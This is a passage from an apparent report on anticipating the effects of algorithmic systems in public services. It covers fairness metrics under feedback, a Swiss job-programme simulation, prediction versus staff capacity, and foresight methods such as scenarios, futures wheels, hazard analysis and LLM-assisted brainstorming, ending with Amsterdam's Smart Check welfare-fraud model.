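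Small-scale effects can make a prediction come true or make it wrong. If a job-seeker gets no course because the model forecast poor prospects, and then stays unemployed, the prediction has helped to fulfil itself. In the pneumonia study, acting on the predictions for asthma patients would have made those predictions wrong. In both cases the model could have been perfectly accurate on past data.

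### Fairness measures that do not last

Developers usually check a model's fairness on the data they trained it on. One criterion, statistical parity, requires the score to be independent of the sensitive trait. A model that flags people above a threshold must then flag the same share of women as of men. Another criterion, equal opportunity, requires the model to flag the same share of women as of men among people who become long-term unemployed.

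Equal opportunity is measured against the outcome, which changes once a service acts on the score. In an invented example, 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men would become long-term unemployed without help. A model flags 30 of those 40 women and 15 of those 20 men, which is 75 per cent in both groups. The service then gives a course to everyone the model flagged, which keeps 20 of the 30 women and 5 of the 15 men out of long-term unemployment. Of the 20 women who still become long-term unemployed, the model had flagged 10, or 50 per cent. For men it is 10 of 15, or 67 per cent. An auditor who checked equal opportunity after launch would find a bias against women, even though the system had helped four times as many women as men.

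Zezulka and Genin cite a similar general result by Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) about two other measures, sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Separation is a stricter form of equal opportunity that also requires the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. Mishler and Dalmasso showed that a model that meets either measure at training must violate it once its output changes decisions. Equal opportunity alone can still hold by chance. If the course had saved a third of the flagged people in each group, the two shares would have stayed equal at 67 per cent. Separation would still have failed, because everyone the course saved would now appear wrongly flagged, and there would be proportionally more of them among the women.

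Statistical parity doesn't involve the outcome, so a score that satisfies it before launch will still satisfy it afterward, as long as the same kinds of people keep losing their jobs. Some statisticians recommend it for that reason, but leaving out the outcome also means that it doesn't measure who ends up out of work.

### From old records to a forecast

The forecast for each group comes from one formula:

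*P*post(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) = Σ *P*pre(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*) × *P*pre(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*) × *P*post(*D* = *d* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*)

The sum runs over every combination of features *x* and decisions *d* that would occur under the new policy. The first factor is the past rate of long-term unemployment among people of that gender, with those features, who attended that programme. The second is how common those features are in the group. Both come from the records. The third is the chance that the new policy would send such a person to that programme. The service has to supply this by stating exactly how it will use the scores. Under a simplified version of the Austrian plan, the chance would be 1 for people whose risk lies between two limits and 0 for everyone else.

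Zezulka and Genin prove that the formula is correct under five conditions:

1. Consistency: the recorded outcome of a person who attended a programme is the outcome that the programme would produce for that person.
2. Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded features, who attended which programme had nothing to do with how they would have fared in each.
3. No unprecedented decisions: the new policy sends people only to programmes that similar people have attended before.
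4. Stable effects: each programme works as well as it used to for people with given features.
5. No feedback: the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

The first step of the proof is to write the post-launch rate as a sum over features and programmes, which is always valid. With no feedback, the old mix of features can replace the new one. Under consistency and unconfoundedness, the past results of people who attended a programme can represent anyone with the same features, and if effects are stable, those results still apply after launch. The third condition ensures that the records contain a result for every combination of features and programme required by the policy.

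In another example with invented numbers, a service has equal numbers of registered women and men, and enough course places for 15 per cent of them.

| Work record | Share of women | Share of men | Long-term unemployed without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Patchy | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Caseworkers now pick 15 per cent of people in each group. The service is considering giving all the places to people with patchy records, which would cover half of them. For women, the formula then gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60) = 38 per cent. A third option also favours people with patchy records but reserves equal numbers of places for men and women.

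| How the service fills the places | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of every kind of person | 39.9% | 34.2% | 5.7 points | 37.1% |
| Patchy records only | 38.0% | 34.0% | 4.0 points | 36.0% |
| Patchy records only, equal places for women and men | 39.0% | 33.0% | 6.0 points | 36.0% |

Reserving equal numbers of places for women and men does not change total unemployment, but it widens the gap between them, because more women than men have patchy records and the women now have fewer places to share.

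### The Swiss simulation

The Swiss records cover people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, since the language regions assigned programmes differently. Some people had attended no programme only because they found work before a caseworker could offer one. Counting them would make "no programme" look more effective than it was. Zezulka and Genin therefore gave everyone without a programme an estimated start date and dropped the 5,076 people who already had a job by then. They used half of the remaining 64,296 people to fit the models and the other half for the simulation.

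Long-term unemployment meant 12 unbroken months without work after the start date. The rate was 43.6 per cent for women and 39.7 per cent for men. Vocational and computer courses each lowered a participant's risk by an estimated 11 percentage points, approximately, and language courses by about 5. Job-search courses raised it by about 3, yet they accounted for 5,868 of the 8,363 programme places in the simulated half. The three most effective programmes had room for only 5 per cent of people.

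The risk model was about 64 per cent accurate, which is typical for such systems. Without any fairness constraint, the share of women it flagged was 11.6 percentage points higher than the share of men. Zezulka and Genin also fitted one version constrained towards statistical parity and another towards equal opportunity. They used each version to rank people for programme places under two policies. One, modelled on Flanders in Belgium, started with those at highest risk. The other, modelled on Austria, started with the middle 40 per cent by risk, followed by everyone else in random order. Each person got either the available programme with the greatest estimated benefit for them or a random one.

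| Order of the queue | Fairness constraint | Programme | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap | Gap with five times the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions in 2003 | – | – | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | – |
| Highest risk first | None | Best | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Highest risk first | Statistical parity | Best | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Highest risk first | Equal opportunity | Best | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
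| Middle first | None | Best | 38.6% | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle first | Statistical parity | Best | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Middle first | Equal opportunity | Best | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Highest risk first | None | Random | 40.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Middle first | None | Random | 40.2% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Every policy beat the actual decisions for both women and men, but the gap between them was wider with the fairness constraints. The constraints lowered women's scores towards men's even though women's actual risk was higher, so women got fewer places in the effective programmes. In Zezulka and Genin's tables, the overall unemployment rate is the same to within a tenth of a point with or without a constraint. This doesn't support the claim in their abstract that the constraints also undermine efforts to lower unemployment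 overall. As in the invented example, the constraints mainly moved help from women to men.

Putting the middle group first did not improve efficiency. If the people at highest risk could not be helped, passing over them should have lowered the overall rate, but it did not. This result agrees with the WIFO evaluation of Austrian programmes. The simulated policy is not quite a test of AMAS, though, because it moved the riskiest 30 per cent of people to the back of the queue, a far larger share than AMAS put in its low group among newly unemployed people with complete records.

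Choosing programmes by estimated benefit made more difference than any change to the risk score. It lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 points compared with random programmes, and by 3.7 points when there were five times as many places. It also narrowed the gap between non-citizens, whose actual rate was 51.5 per cent, and Swiss citizens, whose rate was 35.7 per cent. Helping those at highest risk first and giving them the programme with the largest estimated benefit cut that gap from 15.8 points to 9.5, and to 4.6 with five times as many places.

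Some of these differences are tiny, and Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the estimated benefits. A difference of 0.2 points between the gaps under the two queues is weak evidence for preferring either queue. The estimated gain from targeting may also be too high, because they seem to have picked each person's programme by its estimated effect and then counted that estimate as the result. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate.

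### Equal places and equal results

Fairness constraints can apply to the assignment of programme places instead of the risk scores. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tried this on the same Swiss records in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. They distinguish action fairness, under which each group has the same chance of getting a given programme, from value fairness, which concerns how the groups fare afterwards. They pursued action fairness for groups defined by gender and nationality.

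Bearth and colleagues' rules assigned programmes by age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. Leaving gender and nationality out of the rules did not make access equal, because inputs such as past earnings differ between the groups. They therefore replaced each value with the person's rank within their own group, so that a Swiss woman's earnings were compared with those of other Swiss women. This lowered the link between group and programme from 0.27 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Expected employment over the following 31 months stayed at 17.88 months.

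Fairness reduced the overall result only slightly, but the result had little room to fall, since even sending everyone to a computer course would have produced 17.87 months. Bearth and colleagues also ignored limits on places. Their rules put everyone in a programme, whereas caseworkers had placed only about a quarter of people. In the Swiss simulation, equal access left women worse off because good places were scarce. Equal access also does not necessarily close the employment gap, since giving both groups the same help tends to preserve any initial difference between them.

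### Better scores or more staff

A service that wants to reach more people at risk can improve its model or pay for more staff time. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. In their model, a service wants to find the worst-off share *β* of a population, such as the 15 per cent who will be unemployed longest, and has staff to see a share *α*. It sees the people with the worst predictions first. The quality of the predictions is *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, the share of the worst-off whom the service finds is

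*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*α*), Φ⁻¹(*β*); √*R*²) / *β*

Here Φ⁻¹(*α*) is the cut-off below which a share *α* of a standard normal distribution lies. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables, with a correlation of √*R*², both fall below their cut-offs. The formula is the share of people who are both badly off and predicted to be, divided by the share who are badly off.

If *R*² is 0.15 and *α* and *β* are both 15 per cent, the service finds about 32 per cent of the people it is looking for. Raising *R*² to 0.25 would increase that to about 38 per cent, while seeing 25 per cent of people instead of 15 would increase it to about 47 per cent. The extra capacity therefore adds roughly 2.3 times as much as the better model, a figure that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the prediction-access ratio. Expanding capacity is better value than improving the model if it costs less than 2.3 times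 as much.

Their main result is that a slight improvement in prediction helps most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches the number of people in need. In between, expanding capacity usually helps more. They prove that a small increase in capacity finds at least as many people as an equal increase in *R*² whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, *β* is between 3 and 50 per cent, and capacity is no larger than *β*. The advantage of expanding capacity becomes very large when capacity is very small.

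To see whether this holds outside the formula, they predicted how long 274,515 German job-seekers would stay unemployed. They trained the model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015, because a real employment service would also have to wait for outcomes before it could train a model. The model reached an *R*² of 0.15. If staff had seen the 25 per cent of job-seekers with the highest predicted risk, they would have met 56 per cent of those who became long-term unemployed. To reach three-quarters of that group, staff would have had to see about 40 per cent of all job-seekers. A four-level decision tree, simple enough to print on one sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the long-term unemployed than the model did.

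Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count a person as found once a caseworker sees them, whether or not the caseworker has anything useful to offer. They also assume that seeing somebody unnecessarily does no harm, which is reasonable for an extra interview at a job centre but would not have been for Chicago's police list. In the Swiss simulation, increasing the number of places fivefold lowered the overall rate by 4 points when people got the best programme for them and by 1.7 points when they got a random one. Adding places therefore helps more when a service knows which of its programmes work for whom.

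The answer can also change with the goal. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal distributions with an institution's own data to calculate a "welfare surface", a map of how much good a programme does at each combination of data and capacity. One example was a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, data collection and capacity should grow together. If the same sum counted for more when it went to a poorer household, most of the initial budget should go on collecting data. For German job-seekers, most of the value of prediction came from a person's past dealings with the employment agency. Once the agency had that information, it did better to spend on capacity, at costs assumed for illustration.

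### Strict queues and scarce places

Ranking people by risk can create differences between groups even if the scores are accurate and nobody discriminates. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of sharing out a limited resource. In a strict ranking, everyone in the top category is served before anyone in the next. In a weighted system, each category gets a fixed share of the budget, so nobody is shut out entirely.

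A worked example used October 2024 figures on shelter residents in a large North American city. Families came before single adults in the queue for permanent housing. The rule did not mention refugees, but refugees were more likely than other residents to be in families. With housing for 5 per cent of residents, putting families strictly first gave refugees a 5.5 per cent chance of a place and everyone else a 4.4 per cent chance. An official might dismiss a difference of about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance was about 26 per cent higher. Giving families 70 per cent of the housing and single adults 30 per cent halved this relative advantage to 13 per cent.

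Under strict ranking, the ratio between groups' chances of getting help can become extreme when resources are very scarce. If one group has a 40 per cent chance and another 1 per cent, the first is 40 times as likely to get help. A slightly larger budget that adds one percentage point to each group's chance makes the first about 20 times as likely, although the difference is still 39 points. Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for help notice the ratio more than the difference. This is plausible, but they did not ask any of these people. Their analysis also leaves out how much good the resource does for each group, and a service may want a large ratio if one group needs the help far more.

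A forecast made at one budget may not hold at another. Zezulka and Genin repeated their simulation at several larger capacities, but no smaller ones. A service that introduces scoring to save money, as the Austrian labour ministry came to hope, should also run the simulation with fewer places. Moon and Guha similarly warn against using efficient prioritisation to justify cuts.

### Caseworkers who ignore the score

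The formula's third factor describes what caseworkers will do, and a written policy is only a guess at that. Zezulka and Genin treat the best programme and a random programme as upper and lower bounds on what caseworkers who see the scores might achieve. But both versions assume the service fills its places in queue order. If caseworkers ignore the scores, the overall rate stays at 41.4 per cent, which is worse than the supposed lower bound.

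Swiss caseworkers did ignore predictions in a randomised trial only two years after the period covered by the records. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2007) evaluated the trial, which ran in 21 employment offices from mid-2005 until December, in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. Software estimated how many months of stable employment each job-seeker could expect in the next year under each type of programme, and marked the programmes that were significantly better than the rest. It updated the estimates every two weeks. These were forecasts of benefit, which did best in the simulation.

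The researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to the predictions and 137 to go without. They randomised caseworkers rather than job-seekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for only half of their clients might have applied the lessons to the other half. The trial covered 18,713 job-seekers with predictions available and 16,677 without. Caseworkers kept full discretion, and those with access did not make significantly different choices from those without. They may have trusted their own experience more than the predictions, though it was not obviously a better guide. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers picked programmes no more successfully than chance.

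Polish counsellors, by contrast, rarely overruled their profiling system. One likely reason is that overruling it took extra effort, whereas Swiss caseworkers had to log in and download the prediction even to see it. Behncke and colleagues warn that caseworkers with complete freedom may disregard or even sabotage a system, but that taking the freedom away can damage their motivation and waste what they know about a client's personality and attitude to work. In a randomised evaluation in Kentucky, an American system that automatically referred people to services in order of risk shortened the time they drew benefits by 2.2 weeks.

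A forecast can allow for caseworkers who don't always follow the new policy by mixing the old decisions with the new ones. In the invented example with patchy work records, the gap fell from 5.7 to 4.0 points when every caseworker followed the new policy. If half of all decisions followed it and the rest stayed as they were, the gap would be about 4.9 points. The service could run the calculation for several rates of compliance and measure the actual rate in a live pilot.

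### Old records, hidden differences and crowded courses

The estimated benefits also depend on when the records were made. Computer courses did very well in 2003, when demand for computer skills was growing, as Bearth and colleagues point out. The same course might not lower a job-seeker's risk by 11 points today. Newer records help, but they are never fully up to date, because it takes at least a year to learn who has become long-term unemployed. Zezulka and Genin reply that a recession would not invalidate the method, since they want to isolate the policy's contribution, not predict the economy. That is fair when comparing policies in normal times, but a course may help much less when hardly anyone is hiring, and the ranking of the policies could change too.

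Unconfoundedness is the strongest of the five conditions. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients to vocational courses, part of the courses' apparent benefit came from the clients' motivation. The Swiss data are unusually good here because they capture some of this otherwise hidden information through each caseworker's identity and the caseworker's rating of the client's employability. Many services record less, and caseworkers may deliberately keep some impressions out of the file. To check a forecast afterwards, Zezulka and Genin recommend building some random assignment into the policy, so that people who did and did not get a programme differ only by chance.

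Ordinary randomisation would not show whether a programme still works when many more people take it. A course in writing applications might help its graduates mainly by putting them ahead of other applicants for the same vacancies. If 11 more of every 100 participants find work, but 6 of those jobs would have gone to other unemployed people, the net gain is 5, and if everyone takes the course there may be no gain at all. The Swiss simulation's most striking result, a gender gap of only 0.9 points, came from expanding every programme fivefold, so it depends most on the effects staying the same at that scale. To measure displacement, a service has to offer the programme to different shares of job-seekers in different areas and follow those left out. Crépon and colleagues did this in a French experiment published in 2013, and found that participants' gains came partly at the expense of other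 job-seekers.

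## Foresight and hazard exercises before a system exists

An organisation still deciding whether to buy a system often lacks both the records and the exact policy that a statistical forecast needs. A job centre may hold years of data on who found work, but nothing on what claimants would tell a chatbot instead of a person. Even where a government requires an assessment form, someone has to identify the effects to write in it. At this stage, they have to do so by thinking the change through, using structured methods that come mostly from planning, safety engineering and the study of organisations.

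### Stories about possible futures

A scenario is a short account of a possible future that starts from present events, trends and policies. Military and business planners have used scenarios since the 1950s, and computer scientists have recently taken them up. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a large library of computing papers published from January 2015 to January 2025. Of 555 candidate papers, 59 used scenarios to explore a new technology's future, and 40 of those were published from 2022 to 2024.

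A typical exercise starts with a technology and a group of people it would affect. Experts, members of the group, or both write several stories in which the technology is in use and affects someone. Using several stories keeps participants from arguing about which future is most likely. Participants then discuss what seems wrong, who gains or loses, and what they would change, and the organisers use the answers to revise the design, the rules or the decision to go ahead. In one of the reviewed studies, tenants in social housing adapted researchers' scenario of a future with smart home devices, then worked out what would happen in their own homes.

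People who live with a service know details that its designers don't, but they often have little say in the exercise. Barnett and colleagues found that non-experts wrote, helped to write or judged the scenarios in 64 per cent of the 59 papers. In 21 papers, however, participants could only rank options or give feedback, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those. Participants controlled the whole process in five of the 59 papers.

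Only ten of the papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats and risks. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what people needed and valued. Barnett and colleagues stress that scenarios help people consider what they might face and do not predict the future. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has a lot of influence over which possibilities people consider. For example, a job centre's managers could easily write five scenarios in which no adviser loses a job.

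### Effects of effects

A futures wheel uses a diagram instead of a story to explore the possible effects of a new system. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a version for AI. A team writes the system in the middle of a sheet, imagines that it is in common use, and asks what happens next. Answers that everyone finds plausible go in the first ring. The team then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and again to fill a third. Finally, it marks each effect as good, bad or neutral, groups similar ones, and proposes remedies for the risks.

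In this invented example, every new claimant at a job centre has a half-hour interview with an adviser. Managers are considering a chatbot that would ask about work, health and care duties and then sort claimants into queues for online self-service, ordinary appointments or urgent appointments. The effects in the table are also invented.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims go through faster | Fewer claimants fall behind with the rent | Fewer apply for emergency loans |
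| Advisers hold fewer first interviews | Managers cut adviser posts | Nobody can take over when the chatbot is down |
| Some claimants struggle to type their answers | Charities fill in the answers for them | Charities have less time for debt advice |
| Word spreads about which answers lead to an urgent appointment | The urgent queue grows | The centre tightens the rule, and some people in real need miss out |

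The team would now look for remedies. The centre could send a random one in ten new claimants straight to an adviser, which would keep advisers in practice and let the centre compare the chatbot's sorting with theirs. Testing the chatbot's accuracy would not have shown the need for this, because cutting posts is a decision about money.

A plausible effect can still be unlikely, though. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, an effect in the third ring has only a one in eight chance of happening by that route. The rule that everyone must agree can also exclude good ideas, since an adviser who has watched a similar scheme fail may be the only person who finds a particular effect plausible. A team can avoid losing these ideas by keeping rejected effects on a separate sheet.

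### Working back from a loss

Hazard analysis starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid. In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact, so checking each part separately is not enough. Leveson and Thomas later turned this idea into a procedure called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it to AI in *From Silos to Systems*. Their version counts lost privacy, autonomy or creativity alongside death and injury, and it covers the teams that build and use a system as well as the software.

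The analysis has four steps. In the first, the imaginary job centre would list what it must not lose, such as claimants' homes, their privacy and advisers' time. It would then name the hazards, or conditions that could lead to a loss, and work out what it can control. One hazard is that a claimant facing eviction sits in the self-service queue with nobody due to contact them. The centre controls the questions, the queues and the staff rota, but not benefit law or the company that trained the language model.

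In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers set the sorting rules, the chatbot puts claimants in queues, and the queues determine whom advisers see. Information should come back to managers through complaints, advisers' corrections and reports of missed payments. In the third step, the analysts ask how each action in the diagram could become unsafe. The table lists the possibilities for booking an urgent appointment.

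| How the action goes wrong | What happens at the job centre |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | A claimant facing eviction goes to self-service |
| It happens when it should not | So many people get urgent appointments that real emergencies wait |
| It happens too late | The appointment falls after the eviction date |
| It stops too soon | A claimant loses the connection halfway, and the booking disappears |

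Finally, the analysts look for causes. The chatbot may have no question about housing. Advisers may assume that it has one and stop asking claimants about housing. After the supplier updates the model, the same answers may lead to a different queue. Claimants in self-service may have nobody to tell about a mistake, so managers see short queues and few complaints and conclude that the system is working well. The analysts can then match each cause to a remedy and to somebody who can carry it out. The centre could add a housing question, phone a sample of self-service claimants every week and repeat its tests after each update.

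Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three real systems. One was a Dutch model, still under development, that would warn doctors of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies. They noted that if a hospital required doctors to act on the warnings, the model would in effect control the doctors, even if it was labelled decision support. The Austrian courts argued for years over much the same point. The researchers also noted that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss the danger that a doctor would trust or misread an imperfect alert.

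For the Dutch case, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, then used other research and experts to check whether the hazards made sense. Rismani and colleagues accept that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest having several different analysts compare their lists. The method takes time and expertise. It also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a chatbot and its queues better than colleagues who persuade or protect each other.

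### Purposes that conflict

A hazard analysis needs some agreement about what counts as a loss, and an institution's members may not agree. Organisation researchers use the term "institutional logic" for a shared pattern of beliefs and practices by which people judge what is sensible and legitimate. The state, the market, the professions, corporations and communities each have one. People justify a decision by personal expertise under a professional logic and by profit under a market logic. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) turns this theory into a five-part analysis of the organisations that shape how generative AI behaves.

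The analyst first uses interviews, observation or documents to find out which logics guide the decisions. Frequent talk of "value for money", for example, suggests a market logic. The analyst then asks whether a second logic also guides decisions or only supplies attractive language. To decide this, Sarkar and Faik look at whether the second logic lasts, whether it affects evaluation and accountability, and whether the organisation has a way of settling conflicts between the two logics.

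The third part concerns the institution that will use the system. If a logic behind the system already has some influence there, the system will probably strengthen that logic unless something protects the institution's other purposes, as tenure and faculty control of the curriculum do in universities. The fourth part covers outside pressure, such as protests or regulation, and whether the organisation changes its decisions in response. In the last part, the analyst lists the typical risks of each logic and removes those that the terms of use would prevent.

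AMAS shows why this is worth doing at conception, because its purpose drifted towards saving money while its three groups stayed the same. If interviews at the imaginary job centre fell by half, the finance office might call the chatbot a success while advisers might call it a failure.

Sarkar and Faik's example is a hypothetical university that buys an AI tutor from a supplier. The university officially presents the tutor as a complement to human tutors, but its internal plans include savings on graduate students' labour. Sarkar and Faik conclude that professional and market logics both guide the decision, that the academics on the oversight committee can protect teaching standards, and that nothing protects the graduate students' jobs or their rights over their past work. The first conclusion is weakly supported. They treat the long supply contract as evidence that the combination of logics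 will last, but the contract is mainly evidence that the commercial side will last. Another analyst could read the same facts as a market decision described in professional language. Sarkar and Faik leave testing on a real case to future work.

### Workshops with and without a language model

Language models can now supply ideas for all these exercises. AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, generates examples of how a proposed AI system could harm different groups. As developers write prompts for an AI application, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt and lets the developers explore and edit a set of possible uses, affected people and harms. Both tools are for people working alone, whereas Govers and colleagues wanted to help teams.

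Govers and colleagues designed their tool in five workshops with 28 people. An early version offered ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive. The final version gave hints on request, grouped ideas and looked up real incidents. They then ran ten workshops with 54 other people, half of them with the tool. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered software for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Some teams used a futures wheel, and others imagined what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel. Two of the companion teams brainstormed freely and did clearly worse.

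Five raters with legal or AI engineering jobs scored every benefit, risk and remedy. The table gives the total number of these ideas and how plausible the raters found the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Ideas with tool | Ideas without | Plausibility of risks with tool | Plausibility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 242 | 163 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Kidney allocation | 138 | 98 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

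With the tool, the companion teams produced 48 per cent more ideas, and raters scored those ideas higher on most measures of quality, though not on creativity. For the kidney workshops, Govers and colleagues report 22 per cent more ideas, but the increase calculated from their own counts is 41 per cent. Raters there scored only the uniqueness of the risks and the effectiveness of the remedies significantly higher.

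Each combination of system, method and tool seems to have had only one team, so a few talkative people could account for much of the difference in numbers. The tool also ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed, and a current model might do better on the kidney case. Surprisingly, teams that used the tool to assess the companion named more risks but felt less anxious, and were more comfortable recommending the companion to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). Seeing remedies may have reassured them, perhaps without good reason, since nobody had tried the remedies.

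### Tracing harms to biases and past incidents

A team that identifies a harm may not know which design choice would cause it. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) tried to link harms to five kinds of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. GPT-4 drafted 40 short scenarios about biased systems for medical diagnosis and hiring. At two European universities, 251 students, mostly in computer science and related subjects, each read two scenarios and, for each one, picked up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 also answered the same questions as an additional participant.

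Students most often chose damage to health as the harm to patients, whatever the bias, and usually chose lost opportunities for job applicants. These answers are predictable, so it is more useful to know whether different biases led students to expect different harms. Tantalaki and colleagues tested this in eight contexts, four for each field. The difference was clear only for harms to social groups among patients (*p* = 0.001). Four other contexts met only the lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10, and three did not meet it. The results show only what students thought after an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm.

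Tantalaki and colleagues also left broad effects on society, the harms that matter most for institutions, off their list because these are hard to trace to a particular choice by developers. When students considered how a biased system would harm a hospital, up to 68 per cent picked "diminished health and well-being". The researchers interpret this as damage to the hospital's reputation, which the list seems not to have included.

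Past incidents are a firmer basis for anticipating hazards, because something did go wrong. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that compares a new product with 2,034 incidents from a public collection. GPT-4o classifies products and incidents by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the scale. A ranking model then picks five incidents based on matching features and similar descriptions. A language model drafts a scenario for how each incident could recur and suggests safeguards, and the user can adjust ratings of the scenario's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

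Farsight matches incidents by text similarity, and Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simple method of that kind. For a digital wallet, the simple method returned a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. RiskLens returned an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details, which is much closer to what a wallet's developers should worry about.

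GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens choice in 86.2 per cent of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores that trained the ranking model, so it was partly judging the results of its own scoring. One author judged 50 of the pairs, with a second checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. RiskLens also won 128 of 150 comparisons for products from the following twenty months, which indicates that the ranking still worked on newer products but not that those products went on to cause similar harm.

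Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment, use RiskLens and revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, but there was no control group, and most people would probably prefer their second attempt even without RiskLens. Their requests were more informative than their ratings. They wanted RiskLens to consider vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards, all of which a job centre would need too. Tang and colleagues added 13 such features, and the win rate rose to 91.4 per cent. GPT-4o judged this version by new criteria drawn from the same requests, so this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

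### Long lists, blind spots and familiar harms

A manager with 242 ideas still has to decide which to act on. RiskLens's ratings are one way to choose, but its users were less sure that it had improved how they set priorities (3.52 out of 5) than that it had widened the range of risks they considered (4.24). Hazard analysis does somewhat better because it ties each cause to a loss the organisation has already named. Neither method gives reliable probabilities, so it seems sensible to deal first with effects that would be severe and hard to reverse, such as the loss of experienced advisers.

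Participants can also overlook harms they have no experience of. Everyone in Govers and colleagues' workshops had at least a bachelor's degree, and most of the ECHO students were between 18 and 25. Such groups may include few people who have had to claim benefits with poor eyesight or no fixed address. Inviting people who have is the usual remedy and it helps, but claimants may hesitate to criticise an office that pays their rent, so somebody independent should run the session.

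Language models tend to return harms that people have already written about. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks the tool suggested mostly concerned what the model could get wrong, while people thought more about long-term effects on whole systems. RiskLens cannot retrieve an incident that nobody reported, and news outlets rarely report a slow loss of expertise. A familiar harm can still be new to the team, though, and several participants valued the help when they were stuck. One also admitted that the team became "less critical" of the tool when time was short. Many preferred to exhaust their own ideas before asking for help, which reduces some of the danger while keeping the benefit.

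### Whether the predicted effects occur

The number, variety and apparent plausibility of the effects on a list are not evidence of how many will happen. Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and judged the scenarios in their review, but not whether anything in them came true. Govers and colleagues had raters estimate how probable each effect was, and ECHO and RiskLens also relied on the judgement of people and language models. None of these works, nor those on hazard analysis and institutional logics, reports comparing an exercise's predictions with later outcomes. The case for the exercises therefore rests on their low cost and sensible reasoning, rather than on a record of accurate predictions.

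Listing more possible effects could make a forecast worse. Suppose a launch has ten important effects. One team had listed 40 effects, of which eight occurred, and another had listed 15, of which six occurred. The first team foresaw more of what happened, but 80 per cent of its warnings were false, compared with 60 per cent of the second team's. Which list is better depends on how much harm missed effects and false warnings each do, as with the choice of threshold for a risk score.

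Warnings can also affect the outcomes they predict. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning may look wrong. The job centre should therefore record which warnings it acted on and look for near misses, such as claimants moved to the urgent queue because of a new housing question. For the other warnings, it could write down in advance what would count as the effect and by what date, and have an outsider judge the result. It should also ask a few advisers what they expect, without using any special method, as a status quo comparison.

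Testing foresight on past cases would be quicker. Researchers could give a team the original plan for Chicago's list, with the city's name removed, and see whether anyone predicts that officers will use it to look for suspects. A language model's training data may include accounts of the Chicago case, so a fair test of a model would have to use systems launched after its training data ends.

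## Amsterdam's staged trial of a welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates advised the city to drop it. The city went ahead, testing the model first without consequences for anyone and then on live applications, and abandoned it in November 2023. The council's warnings can therefore be compared with what happened, which is rarely possible after a foresight exercise. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use.

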